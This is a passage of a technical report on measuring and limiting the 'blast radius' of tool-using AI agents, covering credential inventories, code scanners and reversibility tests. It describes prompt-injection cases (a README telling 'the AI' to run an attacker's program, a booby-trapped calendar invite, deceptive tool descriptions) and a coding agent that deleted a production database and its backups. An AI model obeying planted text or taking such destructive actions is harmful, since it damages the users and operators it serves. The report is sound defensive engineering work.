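# Blast-radius analysis for tool-using AI agents: listing services, data writes and prompts

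## What the blast radius of an AI agent is

The blast radius of an AI agent is the most harm it could do, with the access it has, before someone stops it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until a task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, change code and move records between systems, and each of these jobs requires giving the agent some power to affect things outside itself. Blast-radius analysis lists those powers, preferably before the agent goes into service, and identifies the most harmful way the agent could use them.

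### How an agent acts

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To send an email or cancel an order, it needs a second piece of software, called the harness, which builds the model's input, processes its output and calls other programs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a model plus a harness.

In each turn of the loop, the harness assembles the model's input from the system prompt (standing instructions written by whoever runs the agent), the user's request and a list of tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read from or act on something outside the model. Each tool has a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a proposed tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments. If the model proposes a call, the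 harness runs the function, which contacts an outside system, such as a mail server, and presents a credential (a key, token or account that the server recognises). If the credential covers the operation, the server carries it out. The result goes back into the model's input and the next turn begins. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), the loop ends when the agent meets its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to go on.

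The mail server receives a key and a request but not the reasoning behind the request, so it can't distinguish a request based on a misunderstanding from a sensible one. For this reason, Dehghantanha treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output other software has to check before any of it runs.

Many agents get some of their tools from external servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to these servers. An MCP server publishes a list of tools with their descriptions. The harness shows the model those descriptions and passes the model's calls to the server, which runs them. A single connection can add a dozen tools, and a stranger may have written both the code and the descriptions. Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of the company's guidance on AI security, warns that a deceptive description on a third-party tool can trick an agent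 into harmful operations.

That trick works because descriptions, user messages and tool results all reach the model as text in one input. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace it to a failure to separate instructions from data. An attacker can type the text in directly or plant it in a web page, email or document for the agent to fetch. Dehghantanha illustrates the indirect route with a coding assistant that has web access and a shell, a tool that runs any command on a computer. The user asks it to find a popular Python project and set it up. The project's introductory file contains an order, addressed to "the AI", to download a program from the attacker's site and run it. The assistant may well obey, although the user never asked for this. Dehghantanha judges that cleaning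 the input and marking off outside text both help, but that neither is reliable yet.

### From explosives to cloud computing

A blast radius is literally the distance within which an explosion does damage. Engineers have mostly kept using the term, although the Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List* recommends that software projects replace it with "extent" or "affected components", partly because of that origin and partly because translators may get it wrong.

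In cloud operations, "blast radius" has a fairly settled meaning. In their talk *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) architects Begg and Kang (2025) define it as the "maximum impact that might be sustained" in a system failure or faulty change. For example, DSHR's Blog's *Blast Radius* (2021) relays a report of a keynote in which Amazon's Peter DeSantis explained why AWS had put a small backup power supply in every rack of servers. The older supplies were so big that they needed a separate room, and a problem in that room affected much more than a problem in one rack.

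The software counterpart of the small battery is the cell, an independent copy of a service that handles only some of its customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship and gives an example in which ten cells share 100 requests, so that if one cell fails, 90% of the requests still go through. Tang's *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2024) treats fast recovery, alongside isolation, as a way to shrink the blast radius. Chaos engineers, who break parts of live systems on purpose to find their weak points, depend on both isolation and fast recovery. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* describes experiments that were expected to affect a small share of users but spread to more of them through cascading failures, and ended only when the engineers made an emergency stop.

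### Why an agent needs a second question

All of this work is about which other systems fail when one component fails. *Agent Blast Radius*, a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, instead considers the worst thing an agent could do with its current tools and permissions.

The first question does not cover the second, because an agent can do damage while every component is working. The model responds, the harness runs the call, the credential is valid, and the database performs the deletion it received. A service dependency diagram would show no fault. Cells also don't help much if the agent's key opens all ten of them. When a load balancer, the machine that spreads traffic over servers, fails, the failure follows connections that somebody planned in advance. An agent, however, chooses its next step from everything it can reach, and may choose one that no designer had in mind.

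A tianpan.co post opens with a coding agent that tried to fix a credential mismatch and, in nine seconds, deleted a production database together with its volume-level backups. According to the post, the cause was permission scope, not model failure. That seems to understate the model's error, since deleting a database is a terrible way to fix a credential mismatch. But the agent's permissions did determine how much damage its bad reasoning caused.

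### The definition, part by part

Stated in full, the blast radius is the greatest total harm over all sequences of permitted actions that fit into the time before detection. As a formula:

$$B = \max_{s \,\in\, S(R,\,T)} H(s)$$

Here *R* is the agent's reach, *T* is the time until someone detects the trouble and stops the agent, and *H*(*s*) is the total harm of a sequence of actions *s*. The set *S*(*R*, *T*) contains every sequence *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ whose actions all lie within *R* and whose total duration *t*(*a*₁) + … + *t*(*a*ₙ) is at most *T*. In the simplest case the harms add up, so *H*(*s*) = *h*(*a*₁) + … + *h*(*a*ₙ). Often they do not, because two actions that are harmless on their own can do damage together, so the maximum is over sequences rather than single actions.

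Reach (*R*) is the set of all resource-operation pairs that the agent's tools, credentials and network access permit, directly or through other systems. Reading the orders table is one pair and deleting from it is another. An operation is permitted if the outside systems will carry it out, whether or not anyone at the company would approve. Adding "always ask before deleting" to the system prompt does not remove deletion from *R* because, as tianpan.co points out, the model may not follow the instruction when it meets unusual inputs. Replacing the agent's credential with one that lacks the right to delete does remove it, unless another route to deletion remains.

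Indirect routes to a resource are easy to miss. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) ask whether a user named O'Hara could in any way get at file X. To answer, one has to check whether O'Hara has access to the file, then whether he can change the rule about who has access, then whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on. An agent needs the same checks, because if it can edit permissions, it can reach anything it could give itself access to.

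Harm per action, *h*(*a*), is the loss from one call with the worst arguments the tool accepts. It might be measured in money, exposed records or hours of repair work. It includes all the harm the action causes, even after the agent has stopped, such as the harm from an email sent one second before shutdown.

The faster an agent acts, the more damage it can do in a given duration. An agent that makes two calls a second to a tool that deletes one file per call will delete 1,200 files in ten unnoticed minutes. A limit of one call a minute, enforced outside the model, reduces that to ten files. Copies of the agent running in parallel under the same credentials increase the number, and the sum of durations then has to hold for each copy separately.

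The time to detection, *T*, runs until the agent stops, which can be long after the first alarm. Dehghantanha lists "time-to-contain" among the measurements worth taking for an agent system. A short *T* is valuable where harm builds up with each call. A quicker alarm does almost nothing against a deletion that finishes in nine seconds, so limiting that harm requires a smaller *R*.

In practice, people look for the few worst sequences and estimate those instead of working through every possible one. Even this requires that somebody can write *R* down.

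### Harm apart from likelihood

The formula contains no probability of failure. Begg and Kang's definition also takes the failure as given and covers only how bad the consequences could be. Risk in the everyday sense depends on both the probability of failure and the size of the harm, and different work changes each. A better model or a clearer system prompt may make a disastrous call rarer without reducing the damage it would do. A narrower credential reduces that damage, though it may not change the error rate.

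It is practical to assess an agent's blast radius separately from its likelihood of causing harm. An engineer can determine much of the blast radius from configuration files and access rules, but the chance that a model will misjudge an untested situation or fall for a new attack is far harder to estimate. Still, the blast radius alone cannot settle whether to deploy an agent. Many employees could ruin their firms, which hire them anyway because they have reason to think it unlikely. The greater the possible damage, the stronger that reason needs to be.

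Leaving probability out also lets one analysis cover every cause. Google groups accidental and malicious behaviour together as "rogue actions". Its example of an accident is an agent that emails the wrong Mike and so shares private data. In its malicious example, a rule hidden in a calendar invitation makes the agent open the front door when the user later says an unrelated word. A misread instruction falls somewhere between these. It involves no attacker and no slip in execution, but the agent takes the request in a way its author didn't intend. The mail server or door lock receives a valid call in all of these cases, so the list of possible calls is the same.

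Mistakes and attacks differ in how close they come to the maximum. A mistake usually leads to a sequence of actions far less harmful than the worst possible one. An attacker searches for the worst sequence and may spread the actions out so that they look ordinary, which lengthens *T*. The maximum is therefore a much more realistic estimate for attacks than for accidents. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the agent may follow any malicious instruction that reaches the model, and the definition includes that assumption.

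### Two older ideas

Least privilege is the sixth of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The main purpose is to limit the damage from "an accident or error". It also means that fewer programs need an audit when someone has misused a privilege. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the list back to a 1974 article in which Saltzer drew five principles from his experience with Multics, an early multi-user system. In the formula, least privilege makes *R* as small as the task allows. Google treats it as an upper bound on an agent's privileges, and wants the privileges in use at any moment to adapt to the user's request.

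A confused deputy is a program that has its own authority, acts on behalf of someone else, and applies the wrong authority to a request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would then have to use the user's own token for the user's output. An agent that reads a stranger's message and then acts with its operator's key is in much the same position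 as the compiler.

### The example: a support agent with six tools

The rest of this report illustrates the method with an invented example, an online shop that runs a customer-support agent. Customers write to the agent about late parcels, wrong sizes and missing refunds. The agent has a system prompt that sets out the shop's tone and refund policy, and it has six tools.

| Tool | What the shop wants it for |
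|---|---|
| search_help | Finding articles in the shop's help pages |
| get_customer | Looking up a customer's details and past orders |
| update_order | Changing an order, such as its delivery address |
| issue_refund | Paying money back for an order |
| send_email | Writing to the customer about the case |
| http_fetch | Reading a web page, such as a courier's tracking page |

In a typical case, a customer writes that a parcel has not arrived. The agent calls get_customer to find the order and http_fetch to read the courier's tracking page, which lists the parcel as lost. It looks up the rule for lost parcels with search_help, refunds the customer with issue_refund, and confirms the refund with send_email. The exchange takes a minute or two, and no staff member reads it.

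## Listing the external services an agent can reach

Working out what an agent can reach starts with listing the databases, payment providers, mail servers and other outside systems that carry out its calls or receive its data. According to tianpan.co's *The Pre-Launch Blast Radius Inventory*, most teams discover during their first incident that they have no such list, when they need to know who runs the affected system and what else the agent's credential gives access to. The people who built the agent often can't answer these questions because other teams or companies run the systems it calls.

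### Five steps to a list

The first step is to read the tool registrations in the code. Programmers usually build an agent on a framework, a library that supplies the loop and the harness. In many frameworks, they turn an ordinary function into a tool by writing a marker such as `@tool` above it, so a text search finds most of the tools the company wrote itself. MCP servers are listed in a configuration file, which gives the command or address for reaching each server and often the keys it receives. The file doesn't list the individual tools, so an engineer has to connect to the server and request those. On low-code platforms, where users assemble an agent by joining boxes on a screen, the same information is in an exported workflow file. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, studied 6,003 such files from the platform n8n. They treat a file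 as evidence of the design only, since it doesn't fully show what happens at run time.

The second step is to list every credential available where the agent runs, including those that no tool uses. Keys may be in environment variables, configuration files, secret stores or cloud profiles, and a cloud server often has its own identity with its own rights. The code shows which key a tool uses but seldom what the key permits, so someone has to look that up at the service that issued it. For example, AWS Labs publishes an MCP server for Identity and Access Management (IAM), which controls who may do what in Amazon's cloud. The sample configuration in *awslabs iam mcp server* names an AWS profile, and the server acts with that profile's rights, so two companies running identical code can give their agents very different access.

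The third step is to trace which services each tool reaches. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows a tool named write_file that is described as only writing a file, but its code also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. Agents that pass work to other agents need the same tracing. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a research agent whose only tool is a web search, but which can hand a task to an operations agent that sends email. A list based on the research agent's own tools would omit the mail service. Systems that receive copied data also belong on the list. If one system copies another's records every night, whatever the agent writes to the source ends up in both.

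The fourth step is to add services that receive data without a tool call and so don't appear in any tool list. The model provider usually receives the most data, because the harness sends it the whole input on every turn, including any customer records that earlier calls returned. An error tracker, which collects crash reports for developers, may receive the arguments of a failed call. Logging and usage-statistics services also belong in this group.

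The last step is to run the agent on test cases, record its network traffic and compare the destinations with the list. Any destination missing from the list should be added. A listed service may be absent from the traffic only because the test cases didn't require it, so its absence is not a reason to remove it. Because most traffic is encrypted, the log usually shows which host the agent contacted but not which operation it requested.

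Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, compare code scans with test runs on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. They scanned each server's code, then ran the server in an isolated container, sent it hostile inputs and recorded its file, network and command activity. The code scan flagged two servers and the monitored run flagged all nine, mostly because the scanner could not read JavaScript, the language of the other seven. The monitor may also have flagged activity that any such server produces when it starts, since five of the seven JavaScript servers received exactly the same risk score despite having different flaws, and the set contained no harmless server for comparison.

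### The fields of an inventory row

Each row covers one service and one operation on it, which makes it one element of *R*.

| Field | What to enter | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The exact system, such as the production order database | Finding the system to inspect or shut off |
| Operation | One thing the agent could do there, such as "create refund" | Separating harmless access from dangerous access |
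| Credential and scope | The key or account, and everything it permits | Knowing what to revoke and what else the key opens |
| Data class | Public, internal, customer or payment data | Judging how serious a leak would be |
| Owner | The person or team responsible for the service | Getting a decision to narrow the agent's access |
| Audit log | Where the service records calls, and for how long | Reconstructing what the agent did |
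| Incident contact | The team on duty for that service | Stopping the damage at night or on a weekend |

The row should note whether other programs share the agent's credential, as tianpan.co advises. Revoking a shared key in an emergency stops those programs too, so responders will want to know about them first. For the audit log, the service's own record is usually better than the harness's. The harness can log what it sent, but only the service's record can show for certain what took effect.

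Several groups have proposed standard formats for this information, modelled on the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, point out that a component list may show that an agent includes a browser library but won't show whether it can send an external email without approval. Their format has fields for the owner, tool permissions, credential scope, data class, logs and model provider, and they filled it in for 13 open-source agents. It lets people mark a field as unknown, which is much better than leaving it blank, because a blank field doesn't show whether anyone checked. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials", with a sample entry for an MCP server that can read one folder and write to another. The survey calls it a concept and not yet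 a ratified standard, so a spreadsheet is good enough for now.

### How code analysis finds reachable operations

An agent with six tools is small enough to trace by hand. Larger ones need static analysis, which examines source code without running it. The analysis begins at the entry points, the functions that the model can call. From there it builds a call graph, in which an arrow runs from function *f* to function *g* if the code of *f* calls *g*. It then searches the graph for calls that affect something outside the program, such as deleting a file, running a system command or sending data. If *E* is the set of entry points and *D* the set of these dangerous calls, the reachable ones are:

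$$\{\, d \in D : e \to f_1 \to \dots \to f_k \to d \ \text{ for some } e \in E \,\}$$

The open-source scanner *reachscan* works this way on Python code and follows up to eight calls from each entry point. It labels a dangerous call "reachable" if it finds a path, "unreachable" if it finds none, "module-level" if the call runs as soon as the file loads, and "unknown" if it can't resolve the code. A fifth label covers projects in which it finds no entry points. Its documentation shows a scan of a small weather agent with 3 reachable findings, 117 unreachable ones and 3 at module level. Searching the code for risky calls without tracing paths would have returned all 123.

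A path from the model to a dangerous call may be harmless if the code along it replaces or restricts the model's argument. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that all run a system command. One passes the model's argument straight to the command. Another overwrites the argument with a fixed value, so the model has no influence on what runs. The third checks the argument against a list of permitted values. Telling these apart requires taint tracking, which marks a value as untrusted where it enters the program and follows it through every assignment.

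*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) notes that established taint-tracking analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep treat the output of a model call as opaque, and so lose any path that runs through it. Scanners for agents get round this by marking the arguments of every tool as untrusted, as if the model could produce any value. This pessimistic assumption suits a worst-case estimate.

Even a good analysis of the tools' code gives only part of *R*, because it finds the operations in the code but misses those that the key permits and no tool uses. The credentials therefore have to be listed in a separate step.

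### What Agent Audit measures

Agent Audit (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) scans Python agents and their configuration files for security flaws. The things it examines include tool functions, credentials and MCP servers, which can also be used to build an inventory of the services an agent can reach.

The scanner recognises 12 ways of marking a function as a tool. It gives a suspicious pattern a starting confidence of 0.90 inside a tool and 0.55 in ordinary code. It tracks untrusted values within the function, from its arguments to operations such as running a command or querying a database. If it finds a safeguard on the way, it multiplies the confidence by 0.20. It searches for credentials with more than 40 text patterns and discards strings that look too regular to be real keys. It also reads nine formats of MCP configuration and flags servers with overly broad file access, unverified origins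 or secrets in their settings. Findings with a confidence of 0.92 or more can block a release, and the scanner hides those below 0.30.

With a recognised safeguard, a finding inside a tool drops from 0.90 to 0.18 and, other adjustments aside, disappears from the report. Checking an argument's type counts as a safeguard, even though confirming that a command is text does not make it safe.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 code samples with 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, for a recall of 95% (the share of real flaws it found) and a precision of 87% (the share of its findings that were real). It missed a credential in a documentation file and a background process for which it had no working rule. The false alarms came from its rules for MCP configuration, which flagged some safe settings.

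Semgrep found 10 of the 42 flaws. The paper reports that Bandit, another general-purpose scanner, found 11 and missed 26. Those add up to only 37, so Bandit's published recall of 29.7% isn't comparable with the other two tools' recall. Neither Semgrep nor Bandit raised a false alarm. The comparison shows that general-purpose scanners overlook agent-specific problems, but the same team built Agent Audit and the benchmark, and many of the flaws are of kinds that Agent Audit's rules target. A bigger limitation for making an inventory is that Agent Audit tracks values only within a single function. If a tool passes its argument to a helper function that runs the command, Agent Audit doesn't follow the argument into the helper.

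### A scan of the AWS identity server

*kiff-scan*, another open-source scanner for Python, looks for actions with serious consequences, such as deleting data, moving money or changing credentials, and for anything on the path that could refuse them. Its documentation includes a run on the AWS Labs identity server that found six such actions: adding a user to a group, attaching a policy to a user, writing a policy for a user, creating an access key, deleting an access key and deleting a user. The scan found no check on the path to any of them. The delete_user tool takes an argument named "confirmed", but the model sets it itself.

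The AWS IAM server can do more than the *kiff-scan* result suggests. PolicyLayer's *AWS IAM MCP Server*, a page from a vendor of controls for such servers, counts 29 tools, 17 of which can create, change or delete data. AWS Labs names operations for creating users and roles, but neither is among the six that the scan reported. The scanner's developers report that it missed nothing on this server, but they measured it against a list of expected findings that they had labelled themselves. Creating a user in a cloud account seems consequential enough to belong on any such list. It is safer to begin the inventory with the full tool list and use the scan to decide which rows to examine first.

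The server can also be less exposed than "no check found" implies. AWS Labs documents a read-only switch and lists seven operations that return an error when it is on. The list includes four of the scan's six operations. It omits adding a user to a group and writing a user policy, so someone would have to test whether the switch blocks those two. The switch is set by the command that starts the server, so the source code doesn't show whether it is on. Regardless of the switch, AWS would reject all six operations if the server's AWS profile lacked permission to change identities.

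On ten public projects with 17 expected findings, *kiff-scan* found 11, missed 6 and raised no false alarms. It missed all six because it follows calls up to four steps within one file but not into another, and in larger servers the dangerous call is often in a different file from the tool. In a published audit of *reachscan*, only 0.47% of about 3,900 findings were false alarms, but an audit of reported findings doesn't measure how many the scanner missed.

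### Checks that look absent

In *What I found scanning 3 AI agent codebases for unguarded tool calls*, the developer Guarnelli describes scanning three open-source codebases and counting 669 calls that could have side effects, such as deleting a file, charging a card or starting a program. He found no check in the code for 553 of them (83%).

| Codebase | Calls with side effects | No visible check |
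|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 419 | 332 (79%) |
| Mastra | 185 | 162 (88%) |
| OpenAI Agents JS, framework and examples | 65 | 59 (91%) |

Guarnelli describes this result as an inventory and warns against reading it as a failure rate. His scanner looks for a check in the same function as the call, but many systems put their checks in middleware, which is software that every request passes through before reaching the function, or in a gateway in front of the whole application. A framework may also leave the checks to the companies that build on it, which probably explains why OpenAI's carefully built framework packages had the highest rate in the set, at 94%.

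The scanner matches calls against a catalogue of risky patterns but does not trace a path from the model to each call, so some of the 669 may be in code that no model can trigger, as most of the findings in the weather agent were. Pattern matching can also misclassify calls. An early version of the scanner classed a text-search function as one that starts a program because both are named "exec", and a deletion from a list of sandboxes as a database deletion because "sandbox" contains the letters "db". In a sample from OpenClaw, 30% of the early findings were false. Guarnelli fixed these errors before publishing his totals.

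Cui found a similar proportion in a much larger collection. Across 67 agent projects, a scanner identified 23,866 sensitive operations and detected a possible safeguard for 12.88% of them, leaving 87% with none detected. Cui also tried to reproduce the behaviour in a separate set of 22 cases. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and 20 had safeguards that kept them from qualifying as vulnerabilities under the test conditions. The 22 cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to correct the 87% figure, but they show that a sensitive operation alone is weak evidence of a vulnerability.

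*kiff-scan* can also report a safeguard where none exists. It recognises a check by its name, so it counts a function called "authorize" even if that function approves every request. In an inventory, both "no check found" and "check found" therefore need confirming with the owner of the service, though "check found" is less urgent.

### Where the code runs out

Many tools have no source code available for analysis. The code behind a remote MCP server, for example, runs on somebody else's machine and can change without notice. The inventory can still record the server, the credential the company gave it and the data the agent sends. A network log shows the agent's connection to the server, but the services that the server contacts in turn remain unknown unless its operator discloses them.

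Code can be hard to interpret even when it is available. Wang and colleagues ran their own program and three other inventory tools on the same 100 agent projects. Their program found 784 agents, and the others found 141, 17 and none. The results differ partly because the tools have different aims. The tool that found no agents produced the longest inventory, with 3,615 entries that were mostly models and software packages. Still, a company could get a very different list of its agents depending on which tool it installed.

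The same group searched 5,399 programs for paths by which text in a prompt could influence a risky tool, and found such paths in 238. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but the operation at its end was less harmful than the analysis had rated it, such as reading a local file or running a restricted calculator. Those 25 would still belong in an inventory. The researchers also checked 100 agents with powerful tools but no reported paths, and found nine missed risks. Most involved custom wrappers or tools attached only at run time.

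### Joining code analysis with sandboxes

Adam and colleagues at Brown University propose a way to list a tool's effects reliably and then enforce limits on them. They start from the weaknesses of existing methods. Code analysis can establish that write_file writes to the disk, but not where, because the path isn't known until the model calls the tool. A sandbox, which intercepts operations and blocks forbidden ones, can check the actual path. But a single sandbox around a whole server applies one fixed rule to every request, and a write that is fine in one task may be harmful in another.

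Their design puts a small sandbox around each operation. For instance, the tool's developer replaces a plain file write with a version that checks the path against a policy just before writing. A code analysis then produces a synopsis, a short list of effects such as "the content may go to a file" and "the content may go to the network". A second analysis verifies that the code wraps its effects in sandboxes and never alters the settings those sandboxes receive. When an agent connects, the server sends it the synopsis. Before every call, software on the agent's side compares the synopsis with the user's policy and either blocks the call or sends it on with the sandbox settings for that task.

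The synopsis for write_file would list the hidden metrics call as a network effect, which the tool's description omits. If the user is working on confidential code and the policy forbids network traffic, the software refuses to run the tool. The same tool could run on an open-source project.

The group built a prototype for tools written in Rust and tried it on three scenarios, each in an intended and a harmful version. They recorded sessions with Claude models and replayed them under different protections. The combined method made the right decision in all six cases. Code analysis alone was right in five; it blocked a legitimate file write because it couldn't determine where the file would go. A fixed sandbox around the whole server was right in three, no better than no protection. The designers chose these six cases, which show that the method can work but not how often it would fail in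 ordinary use.

The approach also requires developers to rewrite their tools around the sandboxes, and somebody has to supply a correct policy for each task, which the prototype takes as given. For a remote server, the agent's side would need remote attestation, a hardware-backed proof that the server is running the same code that was analyzed. Adam and colleagues name this as a requirement, but the prototype doesn't include it. The analysis stops where a tool passes work to a shell command, a database or a web service. Adam and colleagues also expect more false rejections in Python and JavaScript, which many tool servers are written in. The synopsis seems useful even without the rest, because a list of effects derived from code is a much better basis for an inventory than a description by the tool's author.

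### The shop's inventory

The online shop from the first section can do all five steps in an afternoon. Its code registers six tools. Five have a fixed purpose and together reach five services, and one of these tools, update_order, writes to two of those services. The sixth tool, http_fetch, requests whatever address the model supplies, so the shop can't list a specific service in its row.

| Service | How the agent reaches it | What the credential permits | Data |
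|---|---|---|---|
| Help-page index | search_help | Reading articles | Public |
| Customer database | get_customer, update_order | Reading and updating records | Names, addresses, past orders |
| Order system | update_order | Reading and changing orders | Order details |
| Payment provider | issue_refund | Refunds and payouts | Payment records |
| Mail service | send_email | Sending to any address | Customer correspondence |
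| Model provider | Every turn of the loop | Running the model | Whole conversations and tool results |
| Error tracker | Any failed call | Submitting reports | Arguments of the failed call |
| Marketing platform | Nightly copy of the customer database | No credential of the agent's | Names, addresses, past orders |
| Cannot be listed | http_fetch | No credential needed for public pages | Anything the model puts in the address |

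The agent therefore has seven direct services, one indirect service and one entry that nobody can complete. An engineer found the marketing platform only by asking the database's owner who else used the data. update_order saves a new delivery address to the customer's record as well as to the order, so a wrong address would reach the marketing platform overnight. This transfer would not appear in the agent's network log, because the database sends the copy itself. The error tracker did not appear in the log either until the engineer made a tool fail on purpose.

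The payment provider yielded the biggest surprise. The code of issue_refund only ever creates refunds, and a code scan would have listed nothing else. On the provider's settings page, however, the engineer found that the key also permits payouts, which transfer money from the shop's balance to a bank account. The shop's bookkeeping program uses the same key to pay suppliers. The payment provider therefore gets two rows:

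| Field | Refund | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Payment provider, live account | Payment provider, live account |
| Operation | Create refund, through issue_refund | Create payout, no tool offers it |
| Credential and scope | Payment key, shared with bookkeeping; refunds and payouts | The same key |
| Data class | Payment data | Payment data |
| Owner | Head of finance | Head of finance |
| Audit log | Provider's event log | Provider's event log |
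| Incident contact | Finance duty phone, then the provider's emergency line | Finance duty phone, then the provider's emergency line |

The payout row belongs in the inventory even though the model has no tool for payouts. A bug in issue_refund, or a new tool that a colleague adds next month, could make payouts available to the model without anyone issuing a new key. The shop can easily prevent this by giving the agent its own refund-only key. This removes the payout row and lets the shop revoke the agent's key in an emergency without stopping payments to suppliers.

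## Listing what the agent can change and whether it can be undone

The inventory so far lists the services the agent can reach and the operations it could perform there. An engineer can't tell from a row like "payment provider, create refund" how bad a wrong call would be, so each row also needs to include the kind of effect the operation has and whether anyone could reverse it.

### Six classes of operation

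| Class | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Returns data and leaves the source unchanged | Looking up an order |
| Create | Adds something new | Opening a return |
| Change | Replaces existing values | Correcting a delivery address |
| Delete | Removes something | Erasing a customer record |
| Send outside | Passes data or money to someone the company doesn't control | Emailing a customer |
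| Change permissions | Alters who may do what | Making a private folder public |

All of these except reading are data writes. Changing a permission also changes a record, but it needs its own class because a single call can give the agent more access and make the rest of the inventory out of date.

An operation can belong to several classes. For example, saving a file under an existing name creates a new version and deletes the old one. The row should list every class that applies, assuming the worst arguments the tool accepts. An address tool that accepts any address can redirect a parcel to a stranger, even if it has only been used to correct typing errors.

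### Why a tool's name is poor evidence

Sorting tools by the verbs in their names can miss many destructive ones. For *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that flags an MCP tool as possibly destructive if its name contains a verb such as "delete" or "send", or if its description, annotations or confirmation code suggest danger. They count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. In 40 code repositories, language models listed every tool and classed 319 as destructive. The program located 188 of those in the code but flagged only 54. Human annotators who checked a separate sample thought the models had classed some reversible actions as destructive, but far too few to explain the gap.

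A read can leak data through its arguments. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks what the weather will be like near an oncologist's office. The agent gives the weather service the full name and street address of a cancer hospital, although the service needs only the city. The call changes nothing at the weather service, but the service's operator can now guess that the user is ill. In a test of 20 everyday tasks on three models, between 81% and 88% of tool calls contained private data that the tool didn't need. With explicit privacy instructions, the figure was still between 36% and 76%. Li and Xu wrote the tasks to contain personal information, and the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are old, so current agents may do better, although data can leak this way with any model.

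Fetching a web page can also disclose data or change something. If the model puts a customer's name and past orders into the web address it requests, the site's operator receives that data before returning a page. Opening some addresses triggers a change, such as cancelling a subscription.

A write that sounds harmless can also reach people. A tool named create_draft might save a document to a shared folder, and the document system might then email the document's first paragraph to everyone who follows the folder, before anyone has published it.

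A tool's description is a slightly better guide to what it changes than its name, though *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that descriptions can stop matching the code through ordinary documentation drift. The most reliable check is to call the tool on a test record and compare the affected systems before and after, including the inboxes of anyone who might have been notified.

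### Three tests of reversibility

Whether a company can reverse a write depends at least as much on the system that holds the data as on the class of write. Deleting a file may be harmless in a folder that keeps old versions, while changing one field in a database without history can permanently erase the old value.

**Does a prior copy exist?** The copy could be an entry in a change history, an earlier version of a file or a backup. Its age matters because a backup made at 2 a.m. doesn't contain an order placed at 9 a.m.

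**Can the agent's own credential destroy that copy?** The coding agent described earlier deleted a production database along with backups that would have passed the first test. Answering this question requires knowing everything the credential permits, not just which tools the agent has. That includes indirect ways of losing a copy, such as shortening how long a system keeps old versions.

**How long does recovery take?** Recovery time includes finding the right copy, reaching someone who may restore it and checking the result. If a restore takes two days and the company can't ship anything in the meantime, the write was damaging even though it was reversible.

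The tests combine into one expression. Let *C*(*w*) be the set of copies of the data from before a write *w*, *K* the set of copies the agent can destroy, and *r*(*c*) the time it takes to restore from copy *c*. The recovery time is then:

$$U(w) = \min_{c \,\in\, C(w) \setminus K} r(c)$$

If no copy is left after removing those in *K*, *U*(*w*) is infinite and the write is irreversible. Suppose a file store has a recycle bin that restores a file in one minute and a nightly backup that restores it in four hours. If the agent's key can empty the recycle bin, the worst-case recovery time is four hours, and any work since the last backup is lost.

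The expression applies to changes and deletions. A newly created record needs no prior copy, since deleting it restores the earlier state. Restoring a prior copy can't undo sending data, because the recipient still has the data.

### Undoing a write and undoing its consequences

Restoring a database row undoes the write, but not what a person or program did based on the row while it was wrong. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways the external effects of an agent's work can be inconsistent with what the agent was supposed to achieve. In one, an agent sends a supplier an offer and later successfully withdraws it, but the supplier has already acted on the offer, and the withdrawal doesn't reverse that action.

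In one example, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total of 1,600 euros is over budget, so the agent cancels the trip. It gets the hotel money back, but the flight is non-refundable. Checking either booking alone would not have revealed the problem, because each was within budget.

Undoing an action is also a write and carries its own risks. If a payment call times out, the harness can't tell whether the payment went through. Repeating the call may pay twice, and reversing it may refund a payment that was never made. Trofimov and Novikov show that better harness logic can't solve this, because the missing information is held by the payment service. The service has to provide a way to handle it, for example by accepting an identifier with each payment so that it can recognise a repeat, or by letting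 the harness look up the outcome of an earlier request.

The inventory should therefore have one column for the technical undo and another for any effects that would remain after it. A single "reversible: yes/no" column hides this difference, and people tend to fill it in based on whether a technical undo exists.

### Writes that people miss

Some writes don't appear in any tool's name or description because another part of the system makes them.

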